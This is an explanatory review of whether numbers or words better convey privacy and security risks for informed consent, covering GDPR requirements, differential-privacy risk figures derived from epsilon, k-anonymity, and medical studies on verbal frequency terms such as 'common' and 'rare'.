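# Numbers or words in privacy and security warnings: which better supports informed consent?

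## What a risk notification has to do for consent to be informed

A risk notification is a short message that tells users about a privacy or security risk when they have to make a decision. Phone apps show one when they ask for location data, and browsers show one when a website looks fake. Most of these messages describe the risk in words. Some researchers have proposed using numbers instead, borrowing from medicine, where doctors and patients discuss side effects in percentages and counts.

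Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Private and If so, how Many?*, used an invented case to compare numbers and words. A long-time customer of a ride-sharing service called CityCar opens the app and sees an unfamiliar pop-up. CityCar now shares statistics about the places its customers visit with the city's Urban Redevelopment Authority, which wants to improve infrastructure and public transport. The statistics are totals, such as the number of customers at each location in the last month, but the authority might still work out from them whether this customer had been to the city hospital.

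In one version of the pop-up, the company promised to use only modified totals so that nobody could learn the customer's personal information, but admitted that "your personal information may be leaked if the company's database is compromised". In another, the customer read that "at most 26 out of 50 statistics will reveal whether you visited a location", and another version used 52% instead of the count. All of them named the technique, differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change a published result.

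The text without figures is a qualitative notification, which describes the risk or the protection only in words. The texts with "26 out of 50" or "52%" are quantitative notifications, which state the size of the risk as a number. The qualitative text mentions the danger of a break-in to the database, which the number does not cover, so comparing the two kinds of notification tests somewhat more than a switch from words to digits.

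CityCar's customer could only press "OK". The researchers deliberately left out the decision so they could study understanding first. They have in mind a request for consent, in which a mobility service asks for data and the customer shares it or declines. A security warning poses a different choice. When a browser flags a phishing page (a fake site built to steal passwords), the user can heed the warning or ignore it, and its designers usually have a firm view of which is right. Researchers judge warnings by whether they lead people to that choice. *From procedures to peril* (Ebert, Fischer-Hübner and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses from safety science that count a warning label as effective if it makes people more careful and compliant.

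A request for consent should not be judged by how many people agree or decline. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth (2024), in *Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, say that privacy risk communication should aim neither to increase data sharing nor to reduce it. If a number frightens half of CityCar's customers into declining, the notification has worked only if those who decline are the ones who mind sharing their data.

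### The parts of informed consent

A person gives informed consent when they understand the relevant risks and agree freely, in line with their own values. In research ethics, it commonly has three parts: information, comprehension and voluntariness, as Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) note in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth use a definition by Bekker, who studies patients' decisions, in which an informed decision uses relevant information about the advantages and disadvantages of every option and fits the person's beliefs.

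Stating a risk as a number is a form of disclosure. It may help people understand the risk, and through that understanding it may bring their choice closer to what they care about. It does not make consent more voluntary, because a pop-up with a single "OK" button offers no choice, whatever text it contains.

Disclosure can also easily fail to produce understanding. Ma and colleagues asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted a learning app, showed them its privacy policy in one of six designs and then gave them a six-question quiz, with five correct answers needed to pass. At the first attempt, 17.4% passed with the policy in plain text, compared with 41.7% with the most successful design, which added a recap in slides. In the three designs that let parents consent whatever their score, 97.3% of those who failed the quiz agreed to the policy, as did 96.9% of those who passed. Because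 parents who understood the policy agreed to it at nearly the same rate, the result does not show that anyone chose badly, but it does mean that a click on "I agree" did not indicate whether the parent had understood.

Nevertheless, 85.4% of parents said in the exit survey that they felt they understood the app's privacy terms, as did 81.5% of the plain-text group. Some of that group's confidence may have come from seeing the correct answers after the quiz.

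### What European law asks

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) contains most of the same elements. Article 4(11), which Erasmus University Rotterdam reprints in *How Informed Consent is described in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, defines consent as "any freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person gives by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The data subject is the person the data are about.

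According to Recital 42 in the GDPR's preamble, for consent to be informed, the person should know at least who controls the processing and what the data will be used for. This is a low minimum, and it doesn't include risk. Under Recital 39, which applies to all processing of personal data, with or without consent, organisations should make people aware of the risks, rules, safeguards and rights involved, and should use clear and plain language. Recitals guide how the articles are read but impose no duties of their own. Neither recital mentions probabilities, so neither gives a reason to prefer a figure such as 52% to a description in words.

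The recitals are stricter about whether consent is free, and they describe two problems that a better notification cannot fix. Consent is not free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. Under Recital 43, consent is also doubtful wherever there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly when the controller is a public authority.

Under the GDPR, organisations must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. But Ebert and colleagues point out that the findings stay inside the organisation or, if a high risk remains, go to the supervisory authority. Users receive a description of data practices and have to infer the dangers themselves, although organisations have a limited duty to explain the consequences of automated decisions. In medicine, by contrast, patients learn of a drug's adverse reactions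 without having to deduce them from how it acts on the body. A reform proposal, Article 88b, would set up central consent management and privacy signals. The think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), expects that this might reduce the number of prompts, but sees no evidence that the signals would be better informed and questions whether they would count as valid consent under Article 4(11).

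Grassl, Gerber and von Grafenstein (2024), in *How Effectively Do Consent Notices Inform Users About the Risks*, examined how well people can identify the risks of three data processing purposes from current consent notices. Many participants identified "intrusion into my privacy" as a risk of all three. They struggled to identify "unequal treatment" and "influencing my decisions", and also had difficulty naming the benefits.

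Most people would probably name intrusion without reading any notice. The risks people missed concern how someone uses the data afterwards, such as offering one customer worse terms than another. This matters for the debate about numbers because a number helps readers judge the size of a risk they already know about. "26 out of 50" counts how often a hospital visit comes to light, but it doesn't help a customer who has never considered what an employer or insurer might do with that information.

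### The argument for numbers

The first argument for numbers is that verbal notifications are too vague. Organisations that use differential privacy tell people that protection exists, sometimes with phrases like "almost no risk". Yet the protection can be anything from very strong to meaningless, depending on how the organisation sets it, and Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth found no notification in earlier surveys of real-world texts that informed people of the setting. A reader cannot tell strong protection from weak if the same sentence describes both, whereas a number would differ between them.

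To get from there to better informed consent, the argument needs five premises:

1. A probability exists that truly describes this person's risk.
2. Words convey that probability less accurately than a number does.
3. People who see the number understand the risk better, and they can tell whether they have understood it.
4. That understanding enters the decision.
5. All of this also holds for people with weak numeracy, meaning little skill in handling numbers and probabilities.

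Whether a true probability exists is especially doubtful for privacy risks. Ebert and colleagues imagine a notice that gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach making the user's location public within twelve months, but add that the data for such a figure are hardly available. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel goes further, as Eunews reports in *GDPR data consent is "fiction", according to a Bruegel study* (2026). He argues that people could not learn from even a perfectly transparent notice how sharing data will affect their well-being, because companies combine and analyse the data in ways no individual can foresee. Differential privacy partly escapes the objection, since its bound is derived mathematically and needs no record of past breaches. But the bound covers only what a publication reveals about a person, so it does not address Martens's concern about the effect on that person's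 life.

Accuracy and understanding need separate premises because readers may not understand even an exact figure. The clause about knowing whether one has understood is needed because customers who realize they don't understand the notification can look for more information or decline, while those who wrongly feel sure will do neither.

People can also understand a risk without that understanding affecting their decision. CityCar's customer may understand the 52% and still accept it because of the snow and the limited bus service. Ebert and colleagues, who favour telling people about risks, concede that easy access to a privacy-friendly alternative does more to encourage protective behaviour than knowledge of the risk. A defender of numbers could give up the premise that understanding shapes decisions and still argue that companies owe people the figure out of respect for their autonomy.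 That is a respectable argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that numbers lead people to choose according to their own values.

A risk notification has to work for people with weak numeracy because each person consents for themselves. If a number greatly helps readers who are confident with numbers but misleads the rest, average understanding may rise while many people's consent becomes less informed.

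### How researchers compare notifications

Evidence on these premises is still limited. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) notes that little research has examined how to communicate quantified privacy risks to people who are about to disclose something. Many of the existing studies are crowdsourced experiments, in which people recruited online complete a short task for pay.

The CityCar study has the usual design. Franzen and colleagues recruited US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them $3. They randomly assigned each participant to see one of seven notifications, six with numbers and a qualitative one that served as the control. Random assignment leaves differences in age, education and attitudes between the groups to chance, so if one group does better than another by more than chance would explain, the notification is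 the likely cause. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could apply what they learned from one notification to another.

Researchers use attention checks because paid participants have a reason to hurry. For one check in this study, participants had to say whether the scenario described a banking, ride-sharing or messaging app. Of 444 submissions, the team discarded 95 for failed checks and 6 for repeat participation, which left 343, or about 49 per notification. The checks make the data cleaner, but the remaining participants read more carefully than someone trying to book a ride. The team had planned for enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so they could easily have missed a small one. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not prove that two notifications work equally well.

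One of the three outcomes researchers look at is objective understanding, which is what a person gets right when tested on the notification. The CityCar participants judged four statements true or false, including one about whether the authority was less likely to know about a hospital visit than if it had received the unprotected data. Guessing would yield two correct answers on average. A fair test can only cover what readers of every version had a chance to learn, so the team did not test whether people had understood the level of protection, which is the information a number adds.

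Felt understanding, which the studies call subjective understanding, is how well a person believes they have understood a notification. Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7, including "I have understood the notification". A high rating is a good sign only if the test score is also high. When people overestimate how much they understand, a reassuring notification may do more harm than a confusing one.

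Decision fit is the degree to which people's choices follow their own privacy concerns. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth measure it as a correlation. Participants fill in a questionnaire about how concerned they are about privacy and decide whether to donate data, and the researchers check whether the more concerned donate less often. A notification does not improve the fit merely by raising or lowering donations overall. Suppose 80% of both concerned and unconcerned people donate, and a new notification lowers both figures to 40%. Donations have halved, but the fit is as poor as before. The fit would improve if the figure fell to 40% only among the concerned.

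The correlation is measured across a group, with general concern about privacy standing in for everything a person values. Someone who worries a lot about privacy may still gladly give CityCar's data to the city to get better buses. That choice is sound by the definition of informed consent, but it counts against the notification in the statistics.

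## What the number in a privacy notification refers to

The premise that a true probability exists is most plausible for differential privacy. But deriving a figure like 52% from its guarantee requires several assumptions, mostly about the person trying to find something out.

### Two databases that differ by one person

Suppose CityCar wants to publish how many of its customers went to the city hospital last month. Imagine two versions of its database that differ only in whether they include the trips of Alice, a customer who went. The count is 42 with her and 41 without her. If CityCar published 42, anyone who already knew about the other 41 visitors would know that Alice had gone too.

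To satisfy differential privacy, the company adds random noise to the count, so it might publish 37 or 50 instead. There has to be enough noise that either database could plausibly have produced the published figure. Formally, for every set S of possible results,

P(result in S, with Alice) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without Alice)

The inequality must also hold with the two databases swapped, and with any other person in Alice's place. The number e is about 2.718, and the company chooses ε (epsilon). At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so a result can be at most about 10.5% more likely with Alice's trips than without them. At ε = 4, the factor is about 55.

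A common choice for a count is Laplace noise, which is centred on zero and has an average size of 1/ε. The published count is off by an average of 10 customers at ε = 0.1 and a quarter of a customer at ε = 4. At ε = 0, Alice's trips have no influence on the result. Franzen and colleagues point out that the same is then true of every other customer's trips, so the statistic would be perfectly private but useless.

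ε itself tells a lay reader almost nothing. It has no unit, and it limits a ratio between probabilities of published results, not the probability that someone learns about a hospital visit. Smaller values mean more protection, and doubling ε squares the factor. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth call the value "practically meaningless" to anyone without an intricate knowledge of the definition.

There is no customary value to compare it with either. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, note that the literature recommends values below 1 while organisations use larger ones in practice. They find no standard way of choosing ε, partly because practitioners themselves struggle to understand what it guarantees. For the redistricting data from the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau set a total of 19.61, spread over many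 queries, according to Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*

Two organisations that both quote ε = 0.1 may also be promising different things if they define "one person's data" differently. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) explains that in real systems the phrase often means everything a user has contributed, but can also mean one user's data for one day. If CityCar used the daily definition, the guarantee would hide a single day of Alice's trips much better than a habit of weekly hospital visits.

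### Two ways to turn ε into a percentage

Converting ε to a percentage requires assuming an observer who makes a guess. Mehner, Nuñez von Voigt and Tschorsch (2021) did this for the worst case in *Towards Explaining Epsilon* and called the result the global privacy risk. Their observer knows everything about the other customers and thinks it equally likely that Alice did or did not go to the hospital.

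When CityCar publishes its count, the observer works out how probable that count would be in each case. Since both cases started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the observer's new belief that Alice went:

P(count, with Alice) / [P(count, with Alice) + P(count, without Alice)]

Dividing the top and bottom by P(count, with Alice) turns this into 1 / (1 + r), where r is the probability of the count without Alice divided by its probability with her. Differential privacy does not allow r to fall below e^(−ε), so the belief can never exceed

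P = 1 / (1 + e^(−ε))

At ε = 0.1 this comes to 0.525, which is where CityCar's 52% came from.

The formula assumes that only two answers are possible. *From Theory to Comprehension* (Nuñez von Voigt, Mehner and Tschorsch, 2024) gives the general version for n equally likely answers: 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−ε)). With ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, the observer can be right up to 75% of the time about a yes-or-no question, but only up to 10% of the time if there are 28 possible answers. With a million possible answers, the limit is only about 2% even at ε = 10 (*Techniques d'anonymisation tabulaire*, 2020). The same ε may therefore protect a person's exact income well but hardly hide whether they visited a hospital.

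Nanayakkara and colleagues calculate a different quantity, using a scenario in which employees say whether they feel adequately supported by their manager. The company sends the manager the number of "no" answers with Laplace noise added. The manager knows that all but one of the employees will answer yes, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the remaining employee will answer no. The true count is therefore 0 or 1, and the manager's best strategy is to guess that this employee answered no whenever the reported number is above 0.5.

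If the employee did answer no, the noisy figure is centred on 1, and the manager guesses wrong only if the noise lowers it by more than a half. For Laplace noise of average size 1/ε, the probability of that is ½e^(−ε/2), so the manager guesses right with probability

1 − ½e^(−ε/2)

| ε | Highest possible belief, 1 / (1 + e^(−ε)) | Correct guesses with Laplace noise, 1 − ½e^(−ε/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52% |
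| 0.5 | 62% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |

The columns differ because Mehner and colleagues' formula gives the observer's belief after the most revealing result possible, while Nanayakkara and colleagues average over all the reports the manager might receive. A report of 1 or more, or of 0 or less, moves the manager's belief as far as the guarantee allows. A report between 0 and 1 moves it less, and a report of exactly 0.5 doesn't move it at all. At ε = 2, about 43% of reports fall between 0 and 1, which lowers the share of correct guesses from 88% to 82%.

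Other methods have no such ambiguous results. In randomised response, chance decides whether people give their true answer or a false one. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues show that, with two possible answers, the stored answer is true with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−ε)), so an observer who takes it as true will be right with that probability. Mehner and colleagues' formula must also cover methods like this.

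The choice of formula hardly matters at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 4 one formula gives the observer an error rate of 2% and the other gives 7%. A company could therefore defend printing either 98% or 93% as the observer's accuracy.

Both formulas also assume the strict form of differential privacy. Many real systems use a looser form, in which the guarantee may fail with a small probability. Kazan and colleagues apply this form to the manager example, with ε = 0.1 and the looser form's extra setting at one in ten million. A manager who starts at 50% then ends up between 48% and 52% with a probability of at least 99%. The true failure rate may be much lower than such calculations allow. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of one common type of noise, in which the paper's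 bounds failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theoretical limit. For these systems, "at most 52%" should still, strictly, be "almost certainly at most 52%".

### The risk that was there before

So far the observer has always started at 50%. This starting point is the base risk, the risk that exists even if Alice doesn't share her data. If an observer starts with some other belief p, the highest belief after publication is

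p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε))

At ε = 0.1, a base risk of 50% becomes 52.5%. Franzen and colleagues print this as 52%, while Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth print it as 53%. Rounding up is safer for an upper limit, but it makes the increase look like three percentage points instead of two. A base risk of 20% becomes 22%, and a base risk of 1% becomes 1.1%. CityCar could truthfully put any of these figures in its pop-up without changing how it protects the data.

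Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth lowered the base risk from 50% to 20% because people in a preliminary study considered 53% a very high risk. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate a more accurate base risk without knowing too much about each contributor. Some of their interfaces therefore let people set the base risk themselves, using a slider that runs from "not busy" to "as busy as it gets". They reason that an observer who guesses that someone visited a place is more likely to be right if the place is popular.

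The slider accounts for differences between places but not between observers. Alice's sister may know that Alice has been ill, while an official at the Urban Redevelopment Authority has never heard of her. They start with different beliefs about Alice and end with different ones, so even a perfectly informed company could not give her one percentage that was true of both.

The switch to 20% also changes what the figure means. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth define privacy risk as the probability that an observer correctly guesses whether Alice visited a location, and they explain 20% as being right about 20 places out of 100. But an observer who would be right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question could give the opposite answer and be right 80% of the time. The 20% and 22% make sense only as the probability the observer assigns to Alice having visited. An observer at 22% would still guess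 that she hadn't. The chance of a correct guess equals the probability assigned to a visit only when the observer starts at 50% and the published result points towards a visit.

A notification can work around the unknown base risk by stating how much an observer's belief could change, rather than what the final belief would be. Sørensen and colleagues cite an argument by the statisticians McClure and Reiter that the final belief alone is too limited a measure of privacy, because it ignores what the observer believed beforehand. Kazan and colleagues derive a limit on the change, (e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1), that holds for every starting belief. The limit is 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 2, as when an observer goes from 27% to 73%. For the manager example, they suggest telling employees that the manager's probability is unlikely to change by more than 2%.

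This is probably the best candidate for a number that is true of everyone who receives the notification, but it doesn't settle how large a change is. In another of their examples, with ε = 1.8, an observer's belief can rise from 50% to 86% or from 10% to 40%. The rise from 50% is larger in percentage points (36 against 30), but the rise from 10% multiplies the risk by more (4 against 1.7). Kazan and colleagues report that critics of differential privacy object to measuring risk by such ratios. These critics argue that people care a great deal about a small increase in an already high risk, but may not mind a large relative increase if the risk stays low.

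The size of the risk increase also depends on the situation used for comparison. Franzen and colleagues compare the risk after publication with the risk if no data were collected, which gives 26 out of 50 against 25 out of 50. Nanayakkara and colleagues compare taking part with not taking part while the survey goes ahead anyway. At ε = 0.1, 52 out of 100 potential reports lead the manager to think that the employee answered no if the employee takes part, against 48 if not. The guarantee is the same, but the difference between sharing and not sharing is four in a hundred instead of two.

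Nanayakkara and colleagues argue that people can rarely stop a whole data collection, so their comparison, between taking part and staying out, is closer to the decision people face. An example in Kazan and colleagues gives another reason to prefer it. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, observers will revise their beliefs about every smoker's health, and a smoker cannot prevent this by declining to take part. A comparison of beliefs before and after publication may count this change as a privacy loss, unless one adds assumptions to exclude it, whereas a comparison of taking part with staying out does not count it.

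### What "26 out of 50 statistics" counts

The CityCar notification read "at most 26 out of 50 statistics will reveal whether you visited a location". Any frequency needs a reference class, the set of cases it counts, and this notification uses the wrong one by counting statistics.

The sentence wrongly suggests that CityCar publishes 50 statistics, of which up to 26 give the visit away. Each further statistic about the same fact weakens the protection, because in the simplest calculation the values of ε add up. If CityCar published 50 statistics about Alice's hospital visit at ε = 0.1 each, the total would be 5 and the worst-case figure over 99%. Kazan and colleagues calculate the effect of repeated queries at ε = 0.05 on an observer who initially considers the fact 50% likely. The limit on the observer's belief passes 80% after 28 queries, or after 51 or 96 with more refined ways of adding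 up. CityCar's statistics covered the last month. If the company released new ones every month at ε = 0.1, and Alice went to the hospital every month, the limit could reach 77% within a year.

Elsewhere in their paper, Franzen and colleagues count "cases", and in one example they count people, with at most 26 out of 50 participants identified. Identifying that many customers would be a disaster for a ride-sharing company, but the mathematics doesn't describe that outcome. It assumes a worst-case observer who already knows everything about everyone except Alice, so there cannot be 49 other customers left for that observer to identify.

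The noise is the random element, so the number should count repetitions of the noise. Suppose CityCar drew fresh noise 50 times for the same trips, producing 50 versions of the hospital count, and published one. A worst-case observer would guess correctly from about 26 of the versions. Nanayakkara and colleagues use this reference class. In their survey, they explained that the company generates many potential reports and sends the manager one chosen at random, and they gave the risk as a number of "potential reports". This is accurate but takes a paragraph to explain, whereas CityCar's wording fits in one line.

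"Reveal" is also too strong a word at ε = 0.1. An observer who tosses a coin is right 25 times out of 50 without any data from CityCar, and has no way of knowing which 25. Publishing the statistics raises this to about 26. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024), in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, quote the statistician Dalenius, who defined a disclosure as a release that lets someone determine a record more accurately than they could without it. CityCar's statistics meet this definition, but they disclose only enough for roughly one extra correct guess in 50. At ε = 4, an observer would be right 93 times out of 100, and "reveal" would be a fair description.

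Nanayakkara and colleagues avoid the word in their text, which gives the number of reports that will lead the manager "to believe" that the employee answered no. This wording rightly covers mistaken beliefs, since a manager can punish an employee for an answer the employee never gave.

### A ceiling and not an estimate

When a leaflet lists dizziness in 13 out of 350 patients, that figure is the rate among patients like the reader. CityCar's "at most 26 out of 50" is an upper limit that holds even if an observer knows everything about every other customer. Such observers hardly exist, so a customer who reads both figures the same way will overestimate the privacy risk.

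The actual risk can be far below the ceiling. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) gives the example of a referendum whose exact results are published. An exact count doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any value of ε, so the worst-case figure would be 100%. However, no realistic attacker knows more than 99% of the votes. In the paper's example, that leaves at least 100,000 votes unknown, and the attacker cannot work out from the result how any one person voted.

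Franzen and colleagues concede that less conservative models might produce less alarming figures, but they have two good reasons for using the ceiling. Other models need details such as the number of people in the data set, which the company doesn't know when it asks for consent. Averages would also disadvantage marginal groups. If Alice is the only customer who travels to a remote clinic, the average risk of all customers is a poor guide to her own, whereas the ceiling still applies to her.

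A limit on what the best-informed observer can learn also holds for observers who know less. In *Beyond the Worst Case*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) count this as a strength of differential privacy, but say researchers do not yet understand well how much more protection it gives against less-informed observers. They develop a framework for calculating this. Until companies can use such results in notifications, the premise that a true probability exists holds only in a weak sense. There is a true upper limit on what an observer with a given starting belief can conclude about Alice, but nobody can tell her the probability that someone will find out.

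### The simpler number of k-anonymity

An older technique, k-anonymity, produces a number that is much easier to explain. The company removes or coarsens identifying details such as age and postcode until every entry in the data set matches at least k − 1 others on those details. If k = 4, an observer who knows that Alice is in a certain group of four has a 1 in 4 chance of picking out her entry. The reference class is obvious because the 4 refers to four actual people, and there is no hidden noise or base risk to explain.

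The 25% is not an upper limit on what the observer can learn. If all four people in Alice's group went to the hospital, the observer learns that she went without working out which entry is hers. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth add that hiding people in groups appears to keep the risk at 0% until someone links the data with another data set that nobody had expected, and then the risk is 100%. Differential privacy withstands such links because it is designed to protect against an observer who already knows everything else. A company that wanted the most understandable figure would therefore be tempted to choose the technique whose figure is less reliable.

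### What the number leaves out

One objection to CityCar's number is that it omits the dangers people may worry about most, such as a break-in to the database. CityCar still stores every customer's exact trips, so a hacker who copied them would get the data without any noise. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth say differential privacy can give no guarantee against such a leak. They also think nobody can quantify the risk, because it depends on future events and human actions, such as more powerful computers or an employee accidentally exposing the database.

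This gap is smaller under local differential privacy, where each person's phone adds the noise before sending the data. The company then never receives the exact trips, so hackers cannot steal them from its servers. But in the CityCar case and the manager survey, the company collects the true data and adds the noise later.

The number also leaves out what happens after someone guesses right. Nanayakkara and colleagues told participants separately that the manager might retaliate with a bad performance review, extra work or an attempt to get them fired. The 52 out of 100 covers only what the manager believes. It would be the same for a tolerant manager as for a vindictive one, although the employee has much more to fear from the second.

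Differential privacy does limit how much including Alice's trips can raise her risk of harm, though, because the inequality holds for every set of results, including the set that would prompt someone to act against her. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her insurer will raise her premium after the statistics come out, even if her trips are not in them. At ε = 0.1, including her trips can raise this chance to at most 11%, provided the insurer learns about them only through the statistics. But this brings back the problem of the base risk, since neither Alice nor CityCar knows the 10% figure.

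A limit on one risk is still information. If two companies use the same formula and the same base risk, a customer would see 52% in the pop-up of the company that uses ε = 0.1 and 98% in that of the company that uses ε = 4. This comparison covers only the risk from published statistics. The company with the lower figure may still be more dangerous to trust if it keeps the original trips on a badly protected server.

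## What words such as "rare" or "low risk" convey

A company that sets ε at 0.1 and one that sets it at 4 would have to print very different percentages, but both could write "low risk". How much information readers lose depends on how they interpret such words. Most research on this comes from outside privacy and concerns words for how often something happens, such as "likely", "common" and "rare".

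### From a word to a number

*Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022) recounts that when Kent asked 23 intelligence officers to put numbers on phrases from intelligence reports, their answers differed widely. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found the same in *Words or Numbers?*, when 149 people in the UK put numbers on five phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses in its reports. But the average answers were mostly close to the panel's definitions. "Likely", defined as at least 66%, averaged 69%, and "unlikely", defined as at most 33%, averaged 27%.

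Individual answers were much further apart, ranging from 25% to 100% for "likely" and from 0% to 80% for "unlikely". Someone took "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 95%. Careless participants probably account for the oddest answers, but the standard deviation was between 11 and 17 percentage points for every phrase. Many readers can therefore misunderstand a phrase even when the average answer is close to the intended meaning.

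Translation makes such phrases even less consistent. Rakotondravony and colleagues asked 250 native speakers of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin to colour tiles in a grid to match each of 18 probability phrases, and to choose phrases for grids that were already coloured. They found no clear one-to-one correspondence between the languages. For a grid with 40% of its tiles coloured, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 phrases and Mandarin speakers only 7. A company that offers its app in several languages may therefore give customers different impressions of the same risk if it uses words instead of a figure such as 52%, which means the same in every language.

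The event being described also affects how people read the word. People often infer different likelihoods from the same word if one side effect is more severe than another, according to *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* (Rosen, Chang and colleagues, 2023). "Common" has no fixed benchmark, so readers rely on their own experience. Someone who had a fever after their first vaccination may expect another when they read that fever is common. Similarly, a customer whose email account was hacked last year may read more danger into "low risk" than one who has never had any trouble.

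Words can also suggest what to do, a property that Bodenberger and Thommes call directionality. CityCar could write that it is "a possibility" or "doubtful" that the authority will learn of a hospital visit. Both phrases could describe a 20% chance, but "a possibility" draws attention to the visit coming out, while "doubtful" draws attention to it staying secret. Numbers are directional too, because people tend to read even a low percentage as a sign that the event may happen.

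Unlike "rare", "low risk" suggests that the risk is small enough not to worry about. In informed consent, that judgment belongs to the person who bears the risk. The phrase also has no fixed numerical meaning. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* (Smith, Webster and Rubin, 2020) lists a study in which Berry and colleagues used a scale that defined "low" as 0.01% to 0.1% and "high" as anything above 1%. On that scale, every percentage CityCar could print would count as high.

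### "Common" and "rare" side effects

The best evidence comparing words with numbers comes from medicine, largely because the European Commission defined the words in its 1998 guidelines for medicine leaflets. A side effect was "very common" if it affected at least 10% of patients, "common" from 1% to 10%, "uncommon" from 0.1% to 1%, "rare" from 0.01% to 0.1% and "very rare" below that. Researchers could then give some people the word and others the matching number, and ask both groups how likely the side effect was.

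In a 2004 trial, Knapp and colleagues described side-effect risks in either words or numbers to 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients who read "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Since "rare" means at most 0.1%, the average estimate was at least 180 times too high among patients who read the word and at least 20 times too high among those who read the number.

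*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials, including the statin trial. People who read the word gave higher estimates of the chance of side effects than people who read the number, by about 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". The researchers in the statin trial had not concealed which group the next patient would join, but excluding that trial did not change the pooled results. Readers of numbers were also more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the drug, by between 0.4 points on a six-point scale for rare side effects and 1.5 points for very common ones.

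All ten trials came from two British research groups, which tested only the Commission's terms, mostly with imaginary prescriptions. The definitions, rather than the words, may therefore be at fault. Few people would call something "common" if it happens to 2 patients in 100. In a survey of 1,003 English adults that Yang and colleagues cite, 81.2% thought a "common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 person in 10, which is above the official range.

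Better definitions would correct some of this, but probably not for very small risks. Büchter and colleagues mention a general practice study in which people took "almost never" to mean 9.9% and "rarely" to mean 7.5%. If those are the lowest probabilities people attach to ordinary words, there may be no word for 1 in 1,000.

Even among people who had just read the number, only 9% to 50% gave the correct probability, depending on the trial. Some may have been estimating their own risk instead of the average patient's, and a person who reacts badly to most drugs has good reason to expect a higher risk. But people were assigned to read the word or the number at random, so this cannot explain why the word led to higher estimates.

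Rosen and colleagues ran a similar comparison in January 2022 with 939 US adults who had not yet had all their COVID-19 vaccinations. The researchers used the words and rates that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published and asked people to estimate their own risk. The table gives mean estimates, except for myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), where it gives medians.

| Side effect | Word | Number | Estimate after the word | Estimate after the number |
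|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | common | 47% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| Headache | common | 41% | 45.4% | 40.9% |
| Fever | common | 8% | 41.4% | 15.4% |
| Myocarditis | rare | 0.001205% | 2.0% | 0.001% |

People estimated a risk between 41% and 50% whenever they read "common", even though fever was far less frequent than fatigue. The word was accurate for fatigue and headache only because their true rates happened to be close to what people take "common" to mean. Even for these two, estimates varied much more among people who read the word than among those who read the number. For headache, the standard deviation was 29 points with the word and 17 with the number. The typical person who read the number for myocarditis estimated the risk correctly, but at least a quarter still put their risk at 1% or higher.

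Newer reviews reach the same conclusion about estimates. Smith and colleagues reviewed 72 studies and found that people expect more side effects when they read words instead of numbers. Yang and colleagues, whose review of 28 reports appeared in October 2026, call the work on frequency words their most consistent body of evidence. They found little evidence on what people do afterwards, and no study that directly showed fewer medication errors.

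Printing a word beside a number can still change how people judge a risk. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which adding the word to the numerical range raised the estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, four of them significantly. A notification that reads "low risk (52%)" might therefore give readers a different impression from one that reads "52%".

### When the reader guesses right

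Bodenberger and Thommes tested whether the format affects choices even among readers who translate words such as "likely" correctly, as defenders of words could say many do. Their 200 participants, recruited on Prolific, drew lottery tickets worth either £2 or nothing. The chance of winning was given to 51 of them as a number and to 149 in words. Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. If a random offer exceeded that price, they sold the ticket for the amount offered, and otherwise they kept it. This rule gave them a reason to name the price they really thought the ticket was worth.

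A ticket with a 75% chance of winning is worth 150 pence on average. People who read "75%" asked for 154 pence, and people who read "likely" asked for 140, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers compared the number group only with people who had translated "likely" as 75% to 80%, and adjusted for age and gender, the gap was 23 pence and significant. For "about as likely as not", it was 14 pence. They found no significant difference at 1%, 25% or 99%.

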